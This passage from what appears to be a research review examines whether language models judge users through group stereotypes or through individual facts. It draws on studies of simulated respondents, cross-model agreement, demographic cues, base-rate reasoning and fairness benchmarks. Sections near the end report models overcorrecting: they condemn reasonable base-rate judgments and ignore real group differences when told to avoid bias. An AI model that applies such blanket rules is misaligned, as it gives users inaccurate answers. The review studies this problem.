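| 90% or 50% | Only age or only occupation has an effect | Individualized modeling |
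| 69% | The two effects add up | Individualized modeling |
| 20%, and the combination is common in training text | Either a stored description or reasoning from both facts | Neither |
| 20%, and the combination is rare in training text | Reasoning from both facts | Lookup by age and occupation |

Such tests need many people. With 100 in each of the four groups, the 95% confidence interval for this interaction would be about −3.2 to −1.2, and an interaction half as large would be barely distinguishable from zero.

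### What probes show about overlap

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti spread their 2,500 training messages evenly over the eight combinations of gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor). Gender is therefore uncorrelated with class in these messages, so a gender probe can't score well by detecting class instead. This makes the messages suitable for studying how attributes combine inside a model.

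Whether the directions of the three probes overlap matters for steering. If w_a and w_b are the weights for two attributes, adding N · w_a to the activations changes the score for the other attribute by

N · (w_a · w_b)

Steering a model along one attribute's direction doesn't change its reading along another if the two directions are at right angles. If they overlap, steering the model toward "poor" could also shift its reading of the user's race. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't report the angles between their directions, or whether steering one attribute moved the reading of another. Steering class did change the model's guess about whether the user lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx, but these areas differ in racial makeup as well as income.

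A single cue can change two readings, as users' occupations did for gender and class. This doesn't show that one reading influenced the other, because occupations differ in both pay and the share of workers who are women.

Even a measured overlap would not show whether the model combines attributes. Separate linear probes for gender and class can't show whether the model represents a poor woman as anything more than "poor" plus "female". Researchers could test this directly with the balanced messages by predicting the activations from gender and class separately, then checking whether adding a term for the combination improves the prediction on new messages. They would also have to show that this extra component affects the model's answers.

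### One attribute instead of two

Most of the evidence on combinations of attributes comes from studies in which a model simulates respondents. The model receives each respondent's attributes, so these studies test how it uses them together and not what it infers about its own user.

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) used 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. They asked eight models to distribute 1,000 imaginary people across the answers to each question. The people shared one, two or three attributes, such as race, party or religion. The researchers compared the results with every real subgroup of at least 20 respondents.

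The researchers calculated how each group's answers differed from those of the whole population. They then tested whether the difference for a group such as Black Republicans was closer in direction to the sum of the differences for Black people and for Republicans, or to one of the two alone. Noise favors the single attributes, because the researchers always used whichever of the two was closer. Even if real opinions were perfectly additive, the sum would be the closer match only 49.3% of the time. For real subgroups, it was the closer match 44.4% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 9.3%, compared with the 29.7% expected under perfect addition.

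Real groups' opinions are therefore close to additive, at least in percentage points. On ordinary opinion questions, a model could get most combinations right by looking up two group effects and adding them, so finding no interaction would not count against either reading. The models fail at a simpler task than detecting interactions.

The main analysis compares the errors of all eight models. If a model combines two attributes, its error for the pair should resemble the sum of its errors for each attribute alone. In 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, the error for the pair was closer to the error for one attribute than to the sum. The rate for GPT-4o-mini was 78%. It would have been 40% if the model always added the two and 84% if it always used only one, so the model was about 87% of the way from always adding to always using one. The other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude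 Sonnet 5, the newest tested, were between 83% and 95% of the way. With three attributes, the sum of all three was the best match in only 8% to 10% of cases.

Prompting didn't fix this. The share of cases in which one attribute fit better rose from 79.7% to 83.1% when the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to take both identities into account, and to 85.5% when they asked it to reason step by step.

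The dominant attribute was the one with the larger effect on real opinions in only 53% to 58% of cases, compared with 50% to 52% expected by chance. Race and religion had the largest effects on real opinions, but the models dropped them too often. GPT-4o-mini was especially likely to drop minority identities such as Black, Hispanic, atheist or Jewish, while it kept "White" more often than it should have. Llama 3.1 8B already dropped race too often before it was trained to be a chat assistant.

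This pattern fits lookup by a single label, and counts against both individualized modeling and lookup that adds up group effects. However, the test can't show whether the models dropped an attribute or gave it very little weight, and the neglected attribute may still be present in the activations. The profiles also contained only group labels, so the models had no individual facts to use.

Most of GPT-4o-mini's error comes from misjudging the individual groups, so combining them better would not by itself have made its answers accurate. On average, about 24% of its simulated people would have had to change their answers to match the real subgroup. Adding the model's own single-attribute results gave a figure of 25%, while adding the real single-group results gave 6%.

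### One field that drives the answer

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had filled in questionnaires about their work. Each model received an employee's profile and answered as that employee. The profile included the employee's job, education and a rating of how relevant recent changes at work were to them personally.

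The researchers examined the statement "I don't like changes" in detail, using 31 models and 30 of the employees. The models' answers had an average correlation of −0.72 with the relevance rating, compared with −0.14 among the real employees. The models mostly answered as if people who found the changes irrelevant disliked change. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those of the employees they were simulating.

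One 29-year-old woman rated the relevance of the changes 9 out of 10 but disliked change more than anyone else in the group, answering 4 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash gave her answer as 2 in 19 of 20 attempts and as 1 in the other. Another woman rated the relevance of the changes 2 out of 10 and answered 3, but the model always gave her answer as 4 or 5.

A model that knew only the relevance rating and used it perfectly would have a correlation of −1, because its answers would depend on nothing else, so the gap between −0.72 and −0.14 doesn't by itself prove a mistake. The size of the rating's effect on the answers is more informative. The employees' answers had a standard deviation of 0.83 points, so the best linear guess from the rating should have a standard deviation of about 0.14 × 0.83 = 0.12 points. The models' answers had a standard deviation of 0.55 points on average, so the part predicted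 by the rating had one of roughly 0.72 × 0.55 = 0.40 points. By this rough estimate, the rating influenced the models' answers over three times as much as it should have.

That counts against an individualized model that weighs evidence correctly. It doesn't fit demographic lookup either, because the relevance rating is a fact about the individual. The models seem to treat the rating as a sign that the person belongs to a type, employees who dislike change.

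This was one statement out of 68, and the models didn't exaggerate the effect of every field. When the researchers changed only whether the employee was a manager, answers across all the questionnaires shifted by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing only gender shifted them by 0.06. Changing two fields at once would reveal interactions, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė leave that to future work.

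### Richer descriptions that make people more alike

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that more detailed descriptions made simulated people less distinct inside several models. They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. For each persona, they averaged the model's final-layer activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions, then measured the average distance between personas.

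| Model | Age and gender | With education | With decision style | With background | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.84 | 3.24 | 3.17 | 77% |
| Qwen3 8B, chat | 7.81 | 4.40 | 3.51 | 3.60 | 46% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 7.13 | 6.89 | 5.97 | 65% |
| Qwen 72B, chat | 14.38 | 7.55 | 6.33 | 5.90 | 41% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 7.11 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, chat | 14.19 | 7.89 | 7.17 | 6.43 | 45% |

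Longer prompts don't explain the contraction, because the distances didn't shrink steadily when the researchers expanded the description from 12 to 2,050 tokens and kept the attributes the same.

Averaging could explain some of the contraction. If the activations are an average of k equally influential attributes, each attribute contributes 1/k, and typical distances shrink in proportion to 1/√k. Going from two attributes to five would leave √(2/5), or 63%, of the original distance. The base models kept slightly more than this and the chat models considerably less, so averaging alone can't explain the contraction in the chat models. Contraction isn't evidence against either reading, because small differences in activations can still encode the right facts about each person.

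The researchers also checked whether the models simulated different answers for groups that disagree strongly in real life. Across three tasks, the correlation between real and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. This is evidence that the models misjudge differences between groups, although selecting only groups that disagreed strongly, as the researchers did, tends to weaken such correlations.

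In Qwen 72B, combining political views with gender gave answers relatively close to real people's, while combining political views with religion did not. How useful an attribute is therefore depends on what it is paired with. But an interaction between attributes that makes answers less like real people's is not evidence of individualized modeling.

How much a model's answers narrow also varies by task. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that CoSER-Llama-8B had the least varied personality answers of eight models but the most varied moral judgments. The models that followed their personas most closely exaggerated personality differences far beyond those found in people.

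### Attitudes that fit together too well

People's attitudes are loosely linked. Someone's view on taxes helps predict their view on gun control, but there are many exceptions. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared respondents simulated by 28 models with the US public, using 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. A single underlying dimension explained substantially more of the variation in the models' answers than in people's, and the models' answers lacked some of the weaker patterns found in the public's.

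Controlling for the personas' demographic traits weakened the links between attitudes far more in the models than in people. The links between the simulated attitudes therefore seem to depend on demographics.

Both lookup and careful guessing would have this effect. Suppose a profile explains 10% of the variation in each of two attitudes and pushes both in the same direction, while everything else that affects them is unrelated. The attitudes would have a correlation of 0.10 among real people, but the best guesses from the profile would have a correlation of 1, because they leave out those other influences. Answers that correlate too strongly are a serious problem for anyone who uses simulated respondents to study public opinion, but they don't count against either lookup or individualized modeling. They would count against individualized modeling if a model had also seen some of a person's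 unusual answers and still gave the typical pattern for the rest.

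## What agreement across models and across cues shows

When several models form the same impression of a user, they may all have judged that person correctly, or they may all have learned the same stereotype from similar training text. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the models on users who are typical of their group and users who are not, and checking whether the models make the same mistakes as each other. A related test checks whether a single model treats a fact about the user the same way however the user reveals it.

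### A test with four users

In this invented example, four models estimate how much four users know about software. Models A and B base their estimates on the user's age group, and models C and D use what each user has said.

| User | True level | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher, 71 | Beginner | Beginner | Beginner | Beginner | Beginner |
| Web developer, 25 | Expert | Expert | Expert | Expert | Expert |
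| Compiler engineer, 71 | Expert | Beginner | Beginner | Expert | Expert |
| Gardener new to computers, 25 | Beginner | Expert | Expert | Beginner | Intermediate |

Models A and B agree on all four users but are wrong about the two atypical ones, while C and D agree on only three users but make just one mistake between them. If the test included only the typical users, all four models would agree and be right, so the test would not distinguish between them.

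A and C agree on the typical users but not on the atypical ones. A drop like this means that at least one of the two models is wrong about the atypical users. If agreement doesn't drop, researchers still need to know the users' true levels and should then look at the errors, because A and B agree on everyone, and so would two perfect models. A and B make the same mistakes, and each mistake matches the stereotype of the user's age group. Two models choosing at random between the two wrong levels would make the same mistakes on both atypical users a quarter of the time, so a real test needs many more users.

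Models can also share a mistake because the text is misleading, for instance if the compiler engineer jokes about being hopeless with computers. Asking people to read the same messages would help identify such cases, though human readers may hold the same stereotype.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) uses part of this design. Six frontier models guessed authors' ages from texts that go against the stereotype for the author's recorded age. In ordinary data, formal writers are often older, so a model relying on that association would look accurate. On these texts, the models misjudged authors' ages, and their confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

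*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added language learners' mistakes to sentences that test whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to. At the 30% error level, models lost 3.5 to 5.8 points of accuracy when the right answer fit a stereotype and 8.7 to 11.3 points when it contradicted one. Models seem to rely more on stereotypes when text is harder to interpret, which could lead different models to make the same mistakes about atypical people.

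### Stereotypes and defaults that models share

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a high income, and the study recorded which other attributes the model added. A quarter of the associations that human raters considered harmful stereotypes appeared in at least half of the models. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts, 12 linked Jewish characters with finance, and only 3 linked women with administrative jobs. The study counted a link only if it made an attribute at least twice as common as usual, so more models may share weaker versions of these links.

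About half of the harmful associations appeared in at most two languages. Testing the same user in several languages might therefore help distinguish stereotype lookup from individualized modeling, since a stereotype can change with the language while the facts about the user stay the same.

Models can agree about a user when they have no information about them. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked what kind of person had written each one. When the models guessed, they mostly chose male, White, high-income, urban and highly educated. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The prompt encouraged guessing by listing two options for each attribute and leaving out "unknown". Most of the guesses disappeared when the researchers told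 models to answer "unknown" if there were no clear clues.

### Shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models answering a second set of questions, most with ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

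Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, which is closer to judging people. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Part of this correlation arises because both differences contain the same human rating, including any error in it. If the human and the two models made independent errors of equal size, the correlation would still be 0.5.

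*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closer still to modeling a user. Three models diagnosed what was going wrong for students in 100 excerpts from math tutoring dialogues. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76 to 0.78 between models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between a model and the human consensus. Two human raters had reached about 0.59 with each other before settling their differences, so the models matched the consensus about as well as one person matched another. But the models agreed with each other much more, and their errors tended in the same direction. These errors may not come from stereotypes of students, because the models could also share a tendency to misread certain kinds of mathematical mistake.

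For some tasks, agreement does indicate accuracy. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) had three models infer people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. The models were more accurate in settings where they agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.98. However, this task only involves inferring a group, and agreement is high where names clearly indicate it. All three models could still misclassify someone whose name is unusual for their group.

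Agreement is also less reliable on hard questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13% to 22% of unanimous answers were wrong on three medical benchmarks, but 79% were wrong on the fourth and hardest. Atypical users may be the hard cases for user modeling.

### What to compare agreement with

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that different models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. It compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. For a closer baseline, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded the original study's similarity threshold. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so sharing a prompt explains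 only part of the similarity.

The result also depends on what researchers measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures and found that the models tend to express similar content in different words. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly from 2024 to 2026, 14 showed growing differences between models.

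*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared models with people who had highlighted web documents for their own purposes. Eighteen models ranked the sentences in 120 of these documents by importance. After a correction for sentence position and length, a typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Models can therefore share judgments that people don't, even on a task without a correct answer.

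A suitable baseline for estimates of users is how closely two models' estimates match when each is for a different member of the same group. In the four-user example, A's estimate for the retired teacher matches B's for the compiler engineer as well as it matches B's for the teacher, so A and B agree only about 71-year-olds. C's estimate for the teacher matches D's for the teacher but not D's for the engineer. This comparison doesn't require knowing the users' true levels.

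Holmov and colleagues compared user representations in three models. They subtracted each model's average user representation and measured how closely the representations of the same users aligned across models. The average score was 0.75, where 1 is perfect alignment, compared with 0.01 for randomly matched users. They also transferred user representations from one model to another. When the two models' beliefs about a user had differed, the transfer changed the second model's belief to match the first's in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random mapping.

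The three models therefore share more than a default user. But models that represented only a few labels, such as age, gender and income, could also get a high alignment score, because random matching mixes users with different labels. Matching users at random within each combination of labels would be a stricter test. The mapping between models came from the averages for each category, so the transfer result may also reflect shared categories. No published study appears to have compared how well models agree about typical users with how well they agree about atypical ones.

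### Different cues to the same fact

A user might state that she is Black, have a name that is common among Black Americans, or write in African American Vernacular English. If a model represents one person, each of these cues should update the same estimate. Suppose a cue reveals a fact f and nothing else. Compared with no cue, the model's average answer should then change by

change = [P(f | cue) − P(f)] × effect of f

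If one cue raises the probability of f by 10 percentage points and another raises it by 100, the first should have a tenth of the effect of the second, in the same direction. A cue's weakness can therefore explain a small effect, but not an effect in the opposite direction.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues used 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They also asked three models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue signaled a Black user.

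| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-5.2 | OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement in the model's stored notes | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Name, depending on the list of names | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | About 0% |
| Conversation history | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |

According to the formula, dialect should have had about 15% of the effect of an explicit statement on LLaMA-3.1. This estimate is rough because a model that gave "Black" a 40% probability every time might never answer "Black".

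Tonneau and colleagues then measured how much each cue changed the answer to each question and correlated these changes between cues. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and explicit statements, 0.7 between conversation history and other cues, and 0.49 between dialect and other cues. The correlation does not depend on the overall size of the changes, so a weak cue lowers it only if its effects are small enough for noise to obscure.

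Changes in the answers had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users signaled by the same type of cue, and 0.66 between different types of cue signaling the same race. The type of cue therefore mattered more than the race it signaled. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because adding any stored note or earlier conversation can change an answer, whatever race it suggests.

The direction of the racial gap is more informative. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite gaps, which weakness can't explain. A researcher using only one cue would have disagreed with most cues about the direction 32% of the time. But a name can also suggest social class, and dialect changes the wording of the request, so even an individualized model might respond differently to each.

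OLMo-2 never answered "Black" when the cue was dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in those of the other two models. This suggests that the wording affected its answers directly rather than through a racial label, although OLMo-2 may have represented a race that it didn't report. In most of the combinations, however, answers varied with the race the model inferred.

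*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96, across seven models. It correlated the answers themselves, which depend heavily on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes each cue caused. Even so, the choice of cue affected the conclusions. Explicit statements in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons, while names in the operator's instructions produced them in only one.

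### How many independent opinions

Shared errors make several agreeing models worth fewer independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many from the number of models n and the average correlation ρ between their errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Models judged which of two answers was better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Each was wrong about 8% of the time. Given this correlation, when one is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%.

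Using models with different weaknesses increases the number of effectively independent judges. Six frontier judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. But voting doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Nobody has measured ρ for models' estimates of their users, so these figures can't be applied directly to those estimates.

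What the models agree on matters more than how many agree. If three models classify a 71-year-old as a beginner, either stereotype lookup or individualized modeling could explain it, so their agreement does little to distinguish the two. If they correctly classify her as an expert, lookup by age can't explain it, though lookup by occupation still might. A single model gives better evidence of individualized modeling if it correctly infers that she knows compilers but has never used a spreadsheet, both when she says so and when her questions imply it.

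## Whether individual facts override stereotypes in judgments about people

A stereotype inside a model matters to users only if it affects how the model treats them. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotyped topics could outweigh a user's stated identity in a model's activations, but the model's answers didn't always reflect this. Researchers who test judgment look at outputs rather than activations. They tell a model which group someone belongs to, add facts about that person, and measure how much the model's estimate or decision still depends on the group.

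### Four versions of one question

The full procedure has four conditions: the group alone, the group with an irrelevant fact, the group with a relevant fact, and the relevant fact alone. Suppose the question is whether someone can lift a 40-kilogram crate, which a hypothetical 70% of men and 30% of women can do. The irrelevant fact is that the person has a brother in Leeds, and the relevant one is that they lifted such a crate this morning. Three kinds of judge would answer as follows.

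| What the judge learns | Weighs the evidence | Looks up the group | Treats all groups alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only | Man 70%, woman 30% | Man 70%, woman 30% | Both 50% |
| Sex and the brother | Man 70%, woman 30% | Man 70%, woman 30% | Both 50% |
| Sex and the lift | Both 99% | Man 70%, woman 30% | Both 99% |
| The lift only | 99% | 50% | 99% |

When a fact about a person is decisive, someone who weighs the evidence reaches the same judgment as someone who treats all groups alike. Their judgments differ only when group membership is the best information available. Many bias tests for language models use decisive facts or equal qualifications, so a perfect score is evidence against stereotype lookup but doesn't show that the model weighs evidence.

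The irrelevant-fact condition tests for dilution, in which useless details weaken people's use of what they already know. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports an extreme form. People often reset their belief to exactly 50% after a story clue that carried no information, discarding everything they had learned earlier. They rarely did this when the clue was replaced by a message saying explicitly that there was no information. A test of a language model could include both versions to check whether the model reacts to the useless detail or just to the extra turn.

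### Base rates and descriptions

In a classic task by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read that psychologists have described 100 people, either 30 engineers and 70 lawyers or the reverse. They then read about Jack, who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and estimate the chance that he is an engineer. Jack's description is the same in both versions, so by Bayes' rule the odds in the two versions should differ by a factor of

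(70/30) / (30/70) = 5.4

Kahneman and Tversky found no difference between the versions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, found one. The average estimate was 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. The odds implied by these averages differ by a factor of 1.9, so people use the base rate, but less than they should.

Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave six models a similar problem. Jason is one of 100 professors, of whom either 75 or 25 are computer scientists and the rest work in the humanities. Whatever the description of Jason says, the odds that he is a computer scientist should be 9 times as high when there are 75 as when there are 25. The table shows the factor by which each model's odds differed. The figures for people come from earlier engineer-lawyer studies, where the correct factor was 5.4.

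| | Description typical of neither field | Typical computer scientist | Typical humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral Large | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| People | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the description was uninformative, four of the six models used the base rate almost perfectly, so they showed none of the dilution found in people. When the description was typical of one field, all six nearly ignored the base rate. With 25 computer scientists in the group, GPT-4o gave a 74% chance that a person described like a typical computer scientist was one. That implies the description multiplies the odds by 8.5, so with 75 computer scientists GPT-4o should have answered 96%, but it answered 78%.

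The description helps only because Jason resembles a typical computer scientist. The models used group knowledge about what computer scientists are like in place of group knowledge about how common they are. This may look like individual facts overriding a group statistic, as they should in an individualized model when the facts are strong, but the models still relied on knowledge about the group.

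The models worked through Bayes' rule when "indicate" in the question was changed to "compute", or "probability" to "posterior probability". They did worse when they had to supply the base rates themselves. In another of Li and Rui's tests, Adam was described as resembling a student of agricultural or veterinary science, the rarest of three fields. The models' estimates followed his similarity to a typical student in each field, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. When asked directly, GPT-4o estimated that 2% to 4% of graduate students studied agricultural or veterinary science, but it used figures between 10% and 30% when calculating Adam's chances.

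All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well apply Bayes' rule without prompting. Still, changing a single word in the question can make the same model seem to judge carefully or to stereotype, which is a risk for anyone designing such a test.

### Facts that settle the answer

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has been a standard test of bias since 2022. In one of its stories, two people come into a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other in a wheelchair, and the question is who was unable to understand the discussion. The first version of the story doesn't contain the answer, so the model should reply that there isn't enough information. The second version adds facts that determine the answer, and the test measures whether a stereotype overrides them. In DiscrimEval, a related test, the model makes decisions about jobs and loans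 for applicants who differ only in age, gender and race.

By late 2024, good models scored almost perfectly on both tests. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 0.95 to 1.0 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.97 to 0.99 for GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect. These scores are good evidence that the models didn't let a stereotype override clear facts in short, familiar-looking questions. But a model that always treats groups alike would also score this high.

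Stereotypes can still override individual evidence when that evidence is harder to read. *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition* (2025) asked models to identify a writer's native language from the grammar and word choice of a text. Adding a misleading signature lowered nearly all the models' accuracy to chance or below. The models didn't mention the signature in their explanations and sometimes made up grammar rules to justify their answers. Some reliance on a signature is reasonable, since it is usually a good clue to where a writer comes from, but accuracy below chance means the models let it outweigh the text.

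A model can also treat a fact as more decisive than it is. In Vitali and Banaji's hospital problem, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this by assuming that nurses never perform surgery. When the researchers first asked what share of nurses perform surgery, Claude gave the person who had operated a 100% chance of being the doctor in all 210 sessions. When they asked that question last, Claude's median estimate of that chance was 95%. Stating the assumption first seems to have made Claude apply it more strictly.

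In further experiments, Claude, GPT-4o and people judged a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. Both models always said the two were equally likely to be doctors, as did 93% of people. The models and people also rated someone who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. Each rating was the average of scores from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. The median rating was 1 for Claude, 2 for GPT-4o and 1.75 for people.

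Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because in one experiment the models had used gender base rates earlier in the same session, in a problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. Whether the charge is fair depends on how strongly performing surgery indicates that someone is a doctor. Suppose the man starts with a 60% chance of being a doctor and the woman with 40%, and that doctors are 50 times more likely than nurses to have performed surgery. The chances then become 98.7% and 97.1%, so the person the models condemned would be right by a small margin. If no nurse ever performs surgery, both chances are 100% and "equally likely" is correct. The models' own estimate was that no nurse does, so their verdict on accuracy is consistent with it.

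The other occupations in the study are better evidence of overcorrection. Both models also harshly judged people who said that a man who pours concrete is more likely to be a construction worker than a woman who pours concrete, and they were about as harsh on similar statements about butchers and firefighters. Many people who aren't construction workers pour concrete, so the base rate should still affect the estimate of whether someone is a construction worker. Human raters were more lenient about these jobs, and their ratings in the construction case weren't significantly negative. The models seem to have followed a rule against this type of statement, although the study didn't ask them how many people outside the trade pour concrete.

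### Ignoring differences that matter

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark to catch this kind of overcorrection. It has eight sets of questions, each with 1,000 that call for treating two groups differently and 1,000 that call for treating them the same. One question asks which headwear a clothing store with a no-headwear rule may refuse to let an interviewee wear. US law requires employers to accommodate religious dress, so the answer is a baseball cap and not a hijab, and a model that treats all headwear alike gets the question wrong.

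Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o, which were nearly perfect on the older tests, seldom scored above 0.75 on this one, where guessing gives 0.33. Models with better general knowledge were no better at recognizing real differences. Instructions to avoid bias usually made answers worse, even on questions of fact. Telling a model to be fair could stop it from using a correct base rate it had, so that it switched from answering that women were overrepresented in an occupation to answering that neither sex was.

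In half of the benchmark, the answers depend on values rather than facts. One question, for example, is whether there should be more effort to recruit Black Americans into an occupation where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes such efforts would score badly even if they overlooked no differences between groups, so the factual questions are stronger evidence of overcorrection.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, used only the value-based half but tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They compared direct answers with two alternatives. In one, the model answered, then received the question again, in most versions with an instruction to avoid bias or stereotypes. In the other, the model decided whether group membership was relevant before answering. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results. The first three columns cover only questions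 that call for treating the groups differently, and the last two cover all questions.

| Topic | Direct | Asked again | Two steps | All questions, direct | All questions, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions (from BBQ) | 17% | 1% | 42% | 57% | 69% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% | 12% | 44% | 60% | 69% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 25% | 90% | 60% | 52% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% | 68% | 61% |

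Zhang and colleagues argue that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. The improvement from the two-step method supports this. But overall accuracy fell on two of the topics because the model started to treat groups differently when it shouldn't. On affirmative action, the model judged group membership relevant in 97% of cases during the first step, when it was relevant in only 50%.

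On the affirmative action questions, the final answers depended heavily on the first step, the judgment of relevance. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy over all questions rose to 86% when the researchers supplied the correct judgment for each question and fell to 27% when they supplied the wrong one. The judgment made much less difference on the questions taken from BBQ, where accuracy was 73% with the correct judgment and 67% with the wrong one.

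In seven open models, the researchers also looked for neurons whose activity depended on whether the prompt labeled a question as calling for equal or different treatment. Switching off the 100 neurons per layer most associated with equal treatment cut accuracy on equal-treatment questions by 20.4 points on average, compared with 0.4 points for random neurons. Without a label, the equal-treatment neurons were more active than the different-treatment neurons on most questions in six of the seven models. This suggests that equal treatment is partly a response that the models switch on, separate from what they know about the groups. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers found the neurons by changing a word in the prompt, and some of the neurons may just respond to that word.

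### Inferring an attribute without using it

If models have rules about when a user's group membership may affect an answer, they could form a stereotyped impression of the user and keep it out of some answers. A small informal study in August 2026 looked for this in GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The models readily used stereotypes in fiction, giving José an income of about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000 when asked to invent a story around each name. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both.

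In one test, two users never stated their class, but one mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Each asked the same question about salary. The experimenter then asked the model to estimate the user's current income. Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second, but its salary advice differed by only about 2% (about $147,500 and $145,000). Claude's answers followed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but pointed to Aspen and boarding school as clues.

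Gemini may have inferred the users' class but not used it because doing so would look like discrimination. It may instead have judged, correctly, that what a job pays doesn't depend on how rich the applicant is. Or it may not have estimated the users' incomes until the experimenter asked. Its estimate for the second user is slight evidence for this last possibility, because $85,000 is a high income for someone who can't heat an apartment, and the salary figure Gemini had just given may have raised the estimate.

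The same models did adapt to users when the question was about taste. They tended to recommend romance novels when a request for a book included a greeting and a smiling emoji, and science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. When asked, they said the first user was probably a woman. Their travel suggestions leaned toward safety and wellness for users who seemed female and toward surfing and nightlife for those who seemed male. But an emoji also signals a cheerful mood, and a cheerful book suits that mood whatever the reader's gender. The study can suggest that models use inferences about the user more freely for preferences than for money or medicine, but it used too few prompts to establish where the boundary lies.

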